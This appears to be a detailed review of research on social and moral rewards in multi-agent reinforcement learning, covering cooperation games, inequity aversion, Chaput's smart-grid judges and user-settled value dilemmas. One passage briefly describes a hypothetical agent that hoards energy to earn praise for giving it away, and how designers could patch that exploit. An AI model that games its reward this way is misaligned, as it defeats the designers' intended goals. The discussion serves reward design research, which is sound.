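Diverse training partners helped slightly in the stag hunt, made almost no difference in the mushroom game and did harm in the other two. When the new agents also trained with earlier versions of their partners, those from the selfish populations scored higher in all four games. The averages come from three training runs, so the small gains may be due to chance.

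A plausible explanation for the stag hunt result is that an agent that has met only defectors learns always to defect, while one that has met both defectors and cooperators learns to cooperate with cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents in the mixed population either cooperated or defected regardless of what their partner did. The best reply to all of them was to defect, so the new agent learned to defect and then did badly with partners that return cooperation. Besides training partners that varied in how much they cooperated, it needed some whose behaviour depended on its own. The experiment compared the mixed populations only with selfish ones, so it can't show whether a uniformly prosocial population would have been better or worse for training.

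### Sharing the work without diversity

Uniform groups can avoid the lazy-agent problem if the reward is sensitive to how the group divides its earnings. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other agent with a preference for equality:

U = (a · R^ρ + (1 − a) · R′^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R and R′ are the total future rewards of the agent and its partner, a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls the preference for equality. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the formula is a plain average, so rewards of 8 and 2 score the same as 5 and 5. At ρ = 0.5, the unequal pair scores 4.5 and the equal pair scores 5.

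Wei and colleagues trained pairs of identical agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which cleaning fails half the time. Pairs that learned from the average of both rewards ended with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs. With the new reward, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the pair collected 0.31 apples per step instead of 0.18. In the normal version, both cleaned in six of ten runs. Selfish pairs also split into a cleaner and a free rider every time, so shared reward isn't the only cause of that pattern. These results cover only pairs, and a group of five has many more ways to divide the work.

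### When agents are unequal to begin with

Rewarding agents for equality assumes that a gap between them is a sign that one has behaved worse, which is reasonable only if both had the same chances. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. They serve 1 and 6 years if both cooperate, but 3 and 5 if the second betrays the first. The betrayal shrinks the gap from five years to two, so a reward that penalises envy encourages betrayal.

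The remedy is to place each agent's result within its own range before comparing:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Here e is the agent's running total of rewards, and e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that total has reached so far. After the betrayal, the first prisoner scores 0 and the second 1, which correctly shows who exploited whom. Demir and colleagues also give a heavier social term to agents with more influence on the environment. They have agents estimate one another's position from those they can see and pass on what they know about the rest.

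The experiments used Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. Agents could also remove each other from the game for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With an orientation of 45°, the low earners targeted high earners for removal because this narrowed the gap in earnings. The revised rewards ended this targeting and made the harvest more sustainable. In another version of the experiment, all the agents earned the same, but half had a wider beam for removing others. Ordinary inequity aversion widened the gap between the two groups, and the revised rewards closed it.

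These comparisons change all three things at once, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. The researchers also set the heavier weights by hand. The rescaling has a moral drawback too, because an agent that receives 0.5 per apple counts as fully satisfied when it reaches the top of its own low range. This prevents sabotage, but it takes the unequal rewards as given. Whether that is fair depends on why the rewards differ, which the formula does not take into account.

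### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

All the formulas so far need the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply these, but an agent written by someone else probably would not. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let each agent estimate them from experience. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the same model to what another agent observed and did, to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's position. The estimate can either be part of the agent's reward or change how strongly each update reinforces an action.

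In Cleanup, running totals make an agent that has just cleaned the river look worse off than one that has just eaten, although apples will soon grow for both. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a look-ahead, an estimate of the reward the other agent can expect from its current position. They tested social value orientation, inequity aversion and benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome. The table gives averages over eight runs for Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven. It omits social value orientation, whose results in Cleanup were close to those for benevolence.

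| Agents' reward | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, group total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

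In Cleanup, benevolent agents with access to the true rewards collected the most apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and their total was only about 12% below the highest. Every agent in these groups had the same preference, so this is further evidence that uniform groups can share the work. In Harvest, no social preference helped the poorest agent, and inequity-averse agents with the true rewards fined one another so much that they suffered large losses in some runs. Hughes and colleagues had found that fines protected the apples in their version, so the benefit of envy seems to depend heavily on the settings.

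The method keeps each agent's rewards private but not its behaviour, because every agent receives the others' observations and actions during training. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the look-ahead got positions wrong, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Including benevolence in the update still worked with this limited view.

The estimates also rely on the assumption that the same event is worth the same to everyone. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed this assumption by having two of the five Cleanup agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The estimates still led to a more even division than the true rewards did, but the two agents ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the return. Agents that knew the true rewards did not correct for this either. For agents that represent people with different values, a more promising approach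 is one the researchers suggest for further work, in which an agent would start with its own reward model and use inverse reinforcement learning to correct it based on the others' choices.

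## One learner per household and one judge per value

The smart-grid system of Chaput and colleagues assigns some agents to people and others to moral values. Each building in a neighbourhood has a learning agent that manages its electricity. Each moral value has a judging agent that scores the learners' actions but uses no electricity. Because the judges do the scoring, the learners don't need access to one another's rewards.

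### An hour on the grid

*Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* describes the simulator. A hydroelectric plant supplies a small neighbourhood, and every building also has solar panels and a battery. Each hour, an agent decides how much energy to do six things with: use from the local grid, store from the local grid, use from the battery, give back to the neighbours, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid. It can do all six at once. Each amount is capped at 2,500 watt-hours for a household, 14,100 for an office and 205,000 for a school. The buildings' energy needs come from consumption data for Anchorage, Alaska.

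The agent bases its choice on 11 observations. Three are private: the battery's charge, the building's comfort (how well its consumption met its need) and its balance of sales and purchases. The other eight are the same for every agent and include the hour, the energy available, the median comfort and the share of buildings with less than half the median. An agent can therefore detect that some neighbours are short of energy but can't identify them.

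The system has four moral values:

- Security of supply: it is moral to improve the building's comfort.
- Affordability: it is immoral to make the building pay too much.
- Inclusiveness: it is moral to make comfort more equal across buildings.
- Environmental sustainability: it is moral to avoid trading with the national grid, whose energy is more polluting.

Chaput took these values from research on what policymakers should consider when planning a grid, and rewrote them from the user's point of view. Affordability, for instance, originally meant that people should be able to take part without buying too much. He changed it to a duty to stay within one's budget. He chose energy over trolley problems because its moral stakes are continuous and often mild. In many hours an agent can satisfy every value, and in others it has to compromise.

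The buildings' learners differ in their needs, equipment and experience, but they are all judged by the same four values. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d'agents juges symboliques*, ask what happens when agents follow different value systems, or when one of them is amoral, but these grid experiments don't address that question. Only a later version of the system, described in the next section, takes users' own priorities into account.

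Each hour of the simulation goes through the same loop:

1. Every learner receives its observations and chooses its six amounts.
2. The simulator carries out all the actions and computes the new state of the grid.
3. Every judge scores every learner's action against its own value.
4. A fixed rule combines the judges' scores into one reward for each learner.
5. Every learner updates its Q-values and its policy.

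The judges evaluate only the current hour, which makes the moral rules much simpler to write. They can leave out later consequences because the learners' Q-values include future rewards.

### Fitting a continuous world into a table

The prisoner's dilemma needs a table of only eight Q-values, but here the observations and actions are continuous. Even if amounts were limited to whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 Wh, two of the six would have over a million combinations. Chaput and colleagues handle this with Q-SOM, which extends an algorithm Smith published in 2002. Q-SOM adds two self-organising maps to the table, each a small grid of typical examples that gradually move towards the data. In the version that worked best, one map holds 144 typical situations and the other holds nine typical actions, so the table has 144 × 9 = 1,296 Q-values.

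To act, the agent finds the typical situation closest to its observations and looks up the nine Q-values for it. It draws one of the nine actions at random, favoring those with higher Q-values, and adds a little random noise to each of the six amounts.

The agent discovers better actions through the noise. Suppose the chosen action uses 0.60 of the maximum from the local grid, and the noise raises this to 0.64. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation exceeds the stored Q-value, the typical action moves towards the one just tried. With the learning rate of 0.2 that Chaput and colleagues used, it moves to 0.608. Otherwise, the typical action stays where it is. The agent then updates the Q-value and changes the entries for similar situations and actions by smaller amounts, so it learns something about other cold evenings from a single one. Finally, the typical situations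 near the observation move slightly towards it.

Many learning algorithms reduce the learning rate and random exploration over time so that the policy settles. Q-SOM keeps them constant because the agents have to respond if society's values change years later. The drawback is that the agents never stop experimenting, even when they already behave well.

A variant, Q-DSOM, uses dynamic maps. A dynamic map moves many of its typical examples if none is close to a new observation, but if one is already close, the others stay where they are. The examples therefore spread over the whole range of situations instead of clustering around the most common ones.

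### Comparing the world with and without an agent

Before using judges, Chaput and colleagues tested the learners with ordinary formulas as rewards. Most of these were difference rewards, which measure an agent's own effect on the neighbourhood:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the situation together with everyone's actions, and G is a score for the whole neighbourhood. For equality of comfort, G is 1 minus the Hoover index, which is the share of total comfort that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal.

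Suppose three homes have comforts of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The Hoover index is 0.13, so G is 0.87. Without the third home, G would be 1 because the other two are equal, so the third home's reward is −0.13. Without the first home, G would be 0.83, so the first home's reward is +0.03, as is the second's.

The home with the least comfort receives the penalty because the formula removes that home's comfort from the list without working out how its neighbours would have fared with the energy it used. In effect, it penalises whichever home's comfort differs most from the others'. If one home had a comfort of 0.8 and two had 0.4, the comfortable one would receive −0.17. This can still lead to equality, because a deprived home learns to consume more and an unusually comfortable one to consume less. But when most homes are comfortable, the formula gives them no reason to leave energy for the one that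 is not.

### The learners against two standard algorithms

Chaput and colleagues compared their algorithms with two established neural-network algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG. In DDPG, each agent has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. MADDPG is a multi-agent version in which the second network also receives the other agents' observations, actions and rewards during training. The researchers tuned all four algorithms on the same task and ran each one ten times per setting.

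The table gives the average score for the whole neighbourhood when needs vary over the year. The best possible score is 1. The small neighbourhood has 26 buildings (20 households, five offices and a school) and the large one has 100. The thesis's last chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, gives 50 for the large one, but the building counts in the description of the experiments add up to 100.

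| Reward | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG | Q-SOM, 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of comfort | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Over-consumption and comfort, weighted sum | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Over-consumption and comfort, multiplied | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Over-consumption, with equality added later | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
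| Over-consumption, with equality and then comfort added later | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Some of these goals are easy to satisfy. Agents can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing, and they are perfectly equal if they are all equally cold. The combined rewards are harder to satisfy because energy is scarce in the simulator most of the time, so agents that all seek comfort will over-consume.

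In the last two rows, equality is added to the reward after 2,000 steps, and in the last row comfort is also added after 6,000. Q-SOM's lead over DDPG in these rows could come from handling over-consumption better, but results from a simpler version of the simulator, in which needs are the same every day, help to rule this out. With 26 buildings, Q-SOM and DDPG are almost level on over-consumption alone (0.88 and 0.87) and on equality alone (1.00 and 0.99). When equality is added partway through, Q-SOM scores 0.90 and DDPG 0.79. This is fairly good evidence that Q-SOM copes better with a changing reward, although an average over the whole run doesn't show how quickly the agents recover.

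MADDPG's poor results are surprising, because it has the most information during training. It is so far behind, even on goals where the others do well, that it may have been a poor fit for this simulator. The comparison shows that agents can learn here without their neighbours' data, but it is weak evidence that the data would be useless. *Learning behaviours*, the thesis chapter on these algorithms, suggests that communication could still help. For example, an agent that usually charges its battery at 3 a.m. could wait until 4 a.m. if it knew that another agent had an urgent need at 3 a.m.

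### Judges that follow logical rules

A formula can be a good training signal but hard for a regulator or a resident to read. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the next chapter of Chaput's thesis, therefore replaces the formulas with judging agents that apply explicit rules. One kind of judge uses logic and the other uses arguments.

The logic-based judges, called LAJIMA, are simplified versions of the agents that Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier built in 2016. They keep the part that evaluates actions against moral values and drop the rest. An appendix to the thesis, *Logic-based rules*, lists everything they go by. One rule of the sustainability judge is:

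`valueDefeat(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X > 100`

Under this rule, buying more than 100 Wh from the national grid goes against the neighbourhood's independence from that grid, and under a companion rule, buying 100 Wh or less supports it.

A judge labels each of the six parts of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Its score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if every label is neutral. The learner's reward is the average of the four judges' scores.

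### One action before four judges

Suppose a household uses 1,500 Wh from the local grid, buys 300 Wh from the national grid and sets the other four amounts to zero. Its comfort is 0.9, the median comfort is 0.7 and equality stands at 0.85. No building has less than half the median comfort, over-consumption is low, and the household is within its budget. The printed rules give these labels:

| Part of the action | Security of supply | Affordability | Inclusiveness | Sustainability |
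|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 1,500 Wh from the local grid | moral | neutral | immoral | moral |
| Buy 300 Wh | neutral | neutral | immoral | immoral |
| Sell 0 Wh | neutral | neutral | immoral | moral |
| Give 0 Wh | neutral | neutral | moral | neutral |
| Use 0 Wh from the battery | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Store 0 Wh | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

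The security-of-supply judge approves because the household consumes more than 100 Wh and its comfort is at least 0.8. The inclusiveness judge objects to the consumption and the purchase because equality is below 0.9 and the household's comfort is more than 20% above the median. The reward is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.60.

If the household bought only 110 Wh, it would pollute less, but its reward would still be 0.60. At 100 Wh the reward would jump to 0.69. These thresholds make learning harder, because an agent that is improving sees no change in its reward until it reaches the next one. Mathematical formulas don't have this problem, and Chaput considers it a disadvantage of symbolic rules.

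Every building has the same limit of 100 Wh, which is much stricter for large ones. Random noise of 0.01 in an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes a household's purchase by 25 Wh and a school's by 2,050 Wh, so ordinary exploration will often push a school over the limit.

### What the logical judges rewarded

In the experiments, agents trained by the affordability judge alone or the security-of-supply judge alone scored nearly 1, while those trained by the inclusiveness judge alone reached only about 0.5. The thesis describes inclusiveness as harder to learn.

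The printed rules suggest another explanation. The inclusiveness rules don't check amounts, which is why the household above got credit for giving 0 Wh and blame for selling 0 Wh. When equality is at least 0.9, normally none of the rules applies, so every label is neutral and every building scores 0.5. In an unequal neighbourhood, buildings well below the median comfort typically score 0.75, those near it 0.5 and those far above it 0.25. The average is likely to stay near 0.5 whatever the agents do, so they may have learned to be fair even though the judge could not reward them for it.

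A high affordability score can also be misleading. The affordability judge approves only of selling more than 100 Wh. A household that buys little and stays within its budget gets 0.5, so a score near 1 means the agents learned to sell energy almost all the time. Selling also conflicts with sustainability. If the household in the example sold 200 Wh, its affordability score would rise to 1, its sustainability score would fall to 0.33, and its reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.65.

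The judges also appear to assess the amount of energy an agent asks to move, which may be more than it can move. In an example from the thesis, a household asks to store 2,000 Wh in a battery that holds 500 Wh.

Chaput says that the rules were perhaps too naive and that better ones would give the learners more information. Because the rules are written out, a reader can find these faults without running the simulator, whereas they would have been hidden in a neural network that produced the same scores.

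### Judges that use arguments

*AJAR* (2023) presents the other kind of judge, which uses a graph of arguments for and against an action. An argument in the graph can attack another one. Chaput's thesis gives this example:

- A: The agent did not consume too much.
- B: The agent consumed more than the average.
- C: The agent had been short of energy for several steps.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The judge first removes every argument that is not true of the current situation, together with its attacks. It then accepts the arguments that have no remaining attackers, rejects those that an accepted argument attacks, and repeats this until nothing changes. If all three arguments are true, it accepts C, rejects B and therefore accepts A. If the agent had not been short of energy, the judge would have removed C, accepted B and rejected A. The set of accepted arguments is called the grounded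 extension. Every graph has exactly one, so the judge never has to choose between several consistent sets.

To produce a score, the judge counts the accepted arguments for and against the action. If A counts for the action, B against it and C neither way, the simplest method (arguments for, divided by arguments for and against) gives 1 when C is true and 0 when it isn't. This method can't distinguish three favourable arguments from four when there are none against. Another method, called grad, takes into account how many arguments the graph contains:

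score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (accepted for / all for) − 0.5 · (accepted against / all against)

If three of four favourable arguments and one of two unfavourable ones hold, the score is 0.5 + 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.625. If the fourth favourable argument also held, the score would rise to 0.75. Designers can add as many arguments as they like, so the reward can change in smaller steps than under LAJIMA, which has only six labels per judge.

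Designers can also use attacks between arguments to repair a reward that agents have learned to exploit. Suppose an agent hoards energy in one hour so that it can earn praise for giving it away in the next. A designer who sees "stored too much" alternate with "gave a lot" can add the argument "hoarded in the previous hour" to attack "gave a lot". The experiments did not test such a repair.

AJAR's argument-based judges need more data than LAJIMA's logical ones. A LAJIMA judge receives only one learner's observations and action, while an AJAR judge receives data from the whole grid, which it needs to compare a household's consumption with the average. Neighbours still can't see each other's data, but the judges can, and Chaput acknowledges that some residents may not want to share theirs.

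### Combining the scores

LAJIMA always averages the judges' scores. The AJAR experiments also used the minimum score, which makes the agent concentrate on the value where it scores lowest. For the household in the example, the minimum would be 0.25, from the inclusiveness judge.

If the reward is the minimum score, a badly designed judge that never gives more than 0.2 keeps the reward at or below 0.2, however much the agent improves on the other values. LAJIMA's inclusiveness judge would cause a similar problem, since it gives everyone 0.5 in an equal neighbourhood. Chaput's remedy is to draw one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to 1 minus that score. The reward then depends most often on the agent's weakest value, but sometimes on others. In the example, the chances would be 47% for inclusiveness, 32% for affordability, 21% for sustainability and none for security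 of supply, which already scores 1.

Agents trained by AJAR judges scored above 0.9 with every scoring method and every way of combining the scores. The thesis takes this to mean that the judgments gave the learners enough guidance, and attributes LAJIMA's weaker results partly to its coarser scores. However, the difference is hard to interpret because each set of judges graded the agents it had trained, by its own standard. For example, one AJAR method gives full marks whenever there are at least as many arguments for an action as against it. It was among the highest-scoring methods, which may only mean that it was lenient. A fair comparison of the judges would need to measure the resulting comfort, cost and equality in the same way for both sets.

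Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most of the AJAR experiments but worse with the mathematical rewards, so neither algorithm is clearly the better choice. The thesis did not retune the algorithms for the judges or compare them with DDPG and MADDPG in the AJAR experiments, because those experiments were meant only to show that agents can learn from symbolic judgments.

### Adding and removing a value

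Because each value has its own judge, a designer can add or remove a value by switching its judge on or off, and can replace an outdated norm by removing one judge and adding another. In one series of experiments, the agents started with affordability alone. Sustainability was added after 2,000 steps, inclusiveness after 4,000 and security of supply after 6,000. Another series started with all four values and removed the last three in the same order. The AJAR agents scored above 0.9 in both series. With LAJIMA, the difference between the small and large neighbourhoods was not statistically significant (p = 0.74), which is consistent with the method scaling up but doesn't prove it.

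Separate judges make such changes easy because arguments about one value can't attack arguments about another. A designer can add a graph for privacy without checking how it interacts with the graph for affordability. The drawback is that an argument about a freezing neighbour can't defeat the sustainability judge's objection to buying energy, so the system only averages the two scores.

Under a plain average, adding a judge also makes each existing value count for less, which the person adding it may not notice. Affordability makes up the whole reward when it is the only value, half when sustainability is added, and a quarter when all four judges are active.

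### From the simulator to a real neighbourhood

Chaput describes the system as a proof of concept, not yet suited to real use. All the experiments took place in the simulator, and the designers chose the values. The learning algorithms could move to another domain with some retuning, but someone would have to write new moral rules for it. Some values may also be hard to write down. Chaput gives the example of human dignity and suggests that rules could at least cover the parts of it that people can define.

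He expects lay people to find argument graphs easier to read than logical rules, but did not test this with users. A project funded for 2026 and 2027 continues this work by examining how designers who are not necessarily AI experts could use arguments to build and explain reward functions (Chaput, 2026, *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés*).

For field trials, his thesis proposes a comparative moral Turing test. People would read descriptions of what a human and an artificial agent did, and say whether either seemed less moral. The artificial agent would pass if people did not judge it less moral significantly more often than the human. Residents on the grid could then reject a decision that all four judges had approved.

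## Recognising value conflicts and letting each user settle them

The systems described so far combine the judges' four scores into one reward, so every household's agent pursues the same compromise regardless of what its residents think. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) presents QSOM-MORL, which keeps the scores separate and has each agent consult the person it acts for. QSOM-MORL runs in the same simulator with the argument-based judges. Each agent first learns good actions for every way of weighting the values. It then detects situations where no action is good enough for its user and learns what the user chooses in them. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the sixth chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes the same system and explains why simpler versions failed.

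### Learning good actions for every emphasis

An agent can offer its user only the actions it has learned. If it learned from the average of the four scores, it would discard an action that did very well on sustainability and poorly on everything else, though some users might prefer that action.

Q-SOM keeps a noisy change to an action only if the result exceeds the stored Q-value. When each action has four Q-values, one per moral value, a change can improve two and worsen the others. Chaput and colleagues therefore train five learners, called exploration profiles, which use different weights for this comparison. One profile gives each moral value a weight of 0.25. Each of the other four gives 0.9 to one moral value and 0.033 to each of the others.

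The small weights let the learner pick up improvements in the other three values when the main value stays the same. Suppose an action scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and its noisy version scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). A learner that ignored the last three values would register no improvement. With the small weights, the total rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the learner keeps the change. A loss on the main value is still hard to make up, because the combined gain on the other three would have to be 27 times as large.

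The weights are used only to search for actions, never to choose one for the user. They still affect which actions the search finds, so it may miss one that serves two values well and neglects the other two if no profile has a similar balance. Chaput suggests that a curiosity-driven learner could find such actions.

The learners also need to try their actions equally often. Suppose a well-tested action scores (0.8, 0.7) on two values and another, which the agent has tried only once, scores (1, 0.3). If that single trial was lucky and the second action's true scores are (0.75, 0.3), the first action is better on both values. The apparent conflict is then not real, and asking the user to settle it would waste their time. Each learner therefore picks the action it has tried least often in the current situation, whatever the reward. It can do this because this training takes place before the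 agent acts for anyone.

After training, the user's agent combines the five profiles. Each profile has nine typical actions, so the agent can choose from 45 actions in every situation.

### Why everything looked like a dilemma

In 2019, Bonnemains defined a dilemma, for agents that reason with symbols, as a situation with at least two possible decisions, all of them unsatisfactory. Chaput started from this definition and first counted an action as unsatisfactory if any other action scored higher on at least one value. An agent then faces a dilemma whenever the Pareto front contains more than one action.

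In the first experiments, it always did. Because the scores are continuous, a negligible advantage is enough to keep an action on the front. An action that scores (0.900001, 0, 0, 0) stays on the front alongside one that scores 0.9 on all four values, although almost everyone would choose the second. The exploration profiles make this worse because they are designed to find actions that excel in different ways.

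The number of values matters too. The front contains a single action only if that action is the best on every value. If the scores were random and independent, this would happen half the time with two values and two actions, but only about once in 91,000 situations with four values and 45 actions. In the experiments of Chaput and colleagues, the front contained between 5 and 28 actions, and 16 on average, so an agent that asked the user whenever it contained more than one would have asked every time.

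### A threshold for each value

The solution is to let each user set a threshold between 0 and 1 for every value. An action is acceptable if it meets every threshold, and the situation is a dilemma only if no action does.

Q-values cannot be compared with such thresholds directly, because they grow as training goes on. A Q-value of 6 might be good after 5,000 steps and mediocre after 10,000. The agent therefore keeps a second table, which it updates at the same moments as the first, but as if every reward had been the maximum of 1:

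Q_best(s, a) ← Q_best(s, a) + α [ 1 + γ · max Q_best(s′, a′) − Q_best(s, a) ]

It then divides each Q-value by the matching entry in this table. If the best attainable score is 7, a score of 6 gives a ratio of 0.86 and passes a threshold of 0.8. If the best attainable score is 11, the same score gives a ratio of 0.55 and fails.

Suppose that two actions are available. Action A has a ratio of 0.9 for comfort and 0.6 for sustainability, while action B has 0.7 for comfort and 0.9 for sustainability. Whether this is a dilemma depends on the user.

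| User's thresholds | Action A (0.9, 0.6) | Action B (0.7, 0.9) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.75) | fails on sustainability | fails on comfort | asks the user |
| (0.65, 0.55) | acceptable | acceptable | chooses by itself |
| (0.65, 0.75) | fails on sustainability | acceptable | takes B |
| (0.85, 0.55) | acceptable | fails on comfort | takes A |

In the second row, the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest total score. If both actions have the same best attainable score, that action is B. The total is a sum with equal weights, so whenever several actions are acceptable, the system uses the scalarisation it was meant to avoid. A user with low thresholds who would have preferred A is not told that there was a choice.

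Thresholds can express some preferences that weights cannot. A user who sets both thresholds at 0.4 would get the (0.45, 0.45) compromise from the first section, which no weighted sum selects. The 2023 version also lets users specify alternatives, such as either at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology with only 50% on well-being.

The ratio also has weaknesses. It treats the maximum reward at every step as attainable, even though scarce energy may make this impossible, so a low ratio can reflect scarcity as much as a bad action. It also includes future rewards, so a high ratio can hide a bad action. With a γ of 0.9, an action that earned zero, the lowest possible reward, in the current hour but led to the maximum reward at every later step would have a ratio of 0.9 and pass most thresholds.

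A single threshold also doesn't show how firmly a user holds to it. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) separates targets from limits. In its example from cancer radiotherapy, a clinician wants the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuses any plan below 90%. The dose to the bladder should stay under 513 centigrays and must stay under 601. The clinician looks at a few treatment plans, adjusts one bound and looks again, so the bounds come to reflect what is possible. A household could set its thresholds the same way, instead of fixing them before seeing any options.

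### One answer for many situations

When a dilemma arises, the agent shows its user the available actions. To keep the list short, it removes every action that another one on the front dominates, and then one of any two whose six energy amounts all differ by less than 3%, since the choice between consuming 590 Wh and 600 Wh hardly matters morally. The filter compares amounts rather than scores because two actions with similar scores may still require different things of a household. In early trials, it reduced lists of up to 16 to 20 options to about four to six. In the 2023 experiment, it left two to seven options, with an average of four.

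The agent must also recognise when an old answer applies to a new situation. Observations are continuous, so no two situations are exactly the same. Chaput first tried to group them automatically. Each exploration profile sorts situations into 144 typical ones, so he treated two situations as alike if each of the five profiles matched both to the same typical situation. Over 10,000 steps, this produced 1,826 distinct situations, 55% of which occurred only once. A clustering algorithm did no better. Early dilemmas were so far apart that it kept creating new groups, and it then put even similar dilemmas in separate groups.

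Distance was also the wrong measure, because the minute between 2:00 and 2:01 rarely matters to anyone, while a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might cross a threshold that matters to a particular user. Chaput concluded that users should set the boundaries themselves. When a user chooses an action for a dilemma, they also set a lower and an upper limit for each of the 11 observations, such as the hour or the battery's charge. These ranges form a context, and if a later dilemma falls within all of them, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

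*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) also uses contexts, each of which ranks the objectives differently. Its planner is given the contexts or infers them from expert data, and the paper acknowledges that defining them raises ethical problems. In Chaput's system, the person affected by the result defines them.

When a user draws the range of a context by hand, the situations in it may not all offer the same actions with the same scores, as automatic grouping guaranteed. If someone chooses to buy energy on a cold night and draws the context too widely, the agent will also buy on milder nights, when it has a better option. Chaput mentions storing a rule instead, such as "choose the action that is best for well-being", which would adapt to the options available but would be harder for a user to state than a choice of action.

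### How often the user had to answer

The main test lasted 10,000 steps of one simulated hour each, or about 14 months, and one of the researchers played the user. The agent asked 42 questions, frequently until about step 50, two days into the simulation, and only occasionally after that. The first answer covered a single step because the simulation had just started and most observations still had default values. The second covered about 400 later dilemmas and the third about 800.

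The experiment shows that contexts can save a great deal of work, but it did not test how well thresholds distinguish hard cases from easy ones. Chaput had set his thresholds so high that no action ever passed, so all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. He calls this a worst case, and lower thresholds would have meant fewer questions. The experiment also did not measure whether the 42 answers suited the situations they covered, which averaged roughly 240 per answer.

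Simulated users could have provided such a check, and the thesis proposes three. A "flexible ecologist" takes the most sustainable action that keeps comfort above a certain level. An "activist ecologist" takes the most comfortable action that keeps sustainability above a certain level, and sacrifices comfort if no such action exists. The third user saves money by day and favours comfort at night. The chapter reports no results for any of them, so the count of 42 comes from one person who knew the system thoroughly.

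A separate experiment tested whether the agents had learned a good range of actions. Chaput and colleagues replaced the user with 20 random sets of weights and used each set to choose among the learned actions for 10,000 steps. Every set came close to a perfect score on at least one value, but all of them scored around 0.2 out of 1 on sustainability. A resident who cared most about sustainability would therefore have had no good option to choose, even though the system let them settle every dilemma.

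### The burden of asking

Each of the 42 questions asked over 14 months requires a choice of action and up to 22 limits for the context, which makes more than 900 settings over the whole run. Other ways of asking can demand even more of users. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares three ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer. One of them, comparing every pair of configurations, needed 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue.

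Chaput (2025), in *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, reports the results of a questionnaire about QSOM-MORL. Respondents read about the electricity grid, set their thresholds and worked through four situations. They found the thresholds hard to set because they had to give numbers before seeing any case. Asked whether they agreed with a situation being left to them as a dilemma, they gave 75 favourable answers and 17 unfavourable ones. One respondent did not trust a machine's ethical assessment, while another preferred automation and had "other things to do".

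The answers suggest that many people want a say, although settling four imaginary cases is much less work than using the system for a year. Chaput concludes that a system should also serve people who would rather not interact with it. They could set low thresholds, but the agent would then settle real conflicts by adding up scores. He recommends setting the thresholds too high rather than too low, because the agent then asks the user too often instead of acting against their wishes. This advice holds only if users answer carefully, and a tired user may click the first option.

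Some respondents also wanted to edit an action directly. This is difficult because the agent scores each action on the assumption that it will follow its usual policy afterwards. If the user changes what the agent does at 6 p.m., the battery may be empty at 8 p.m., and the scores behind the agent's earlier choices no longer hold.

A real home would also need a way to postpone questions. The prototype waits for an answer, even if the user is asleep. Chaput suggests that the agent could take a default action, such as the one with the highest average score, and ask the user about the dilemma later. The user would then be correcting decisions after the fact, at least the first time each kind of dilemma came up.

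### Choosing actions or setting weights

Alternatively, users can set weights once and let the agent choose actions for them. This takes less of their attention, but it requires an exchange rate between values, such as how much comfort a given gain in sustainability is worth. Users don't need a common scale to choose an action themselves. For example, a resident can decide to use less heating this evening without specifying what to do on other evenings.

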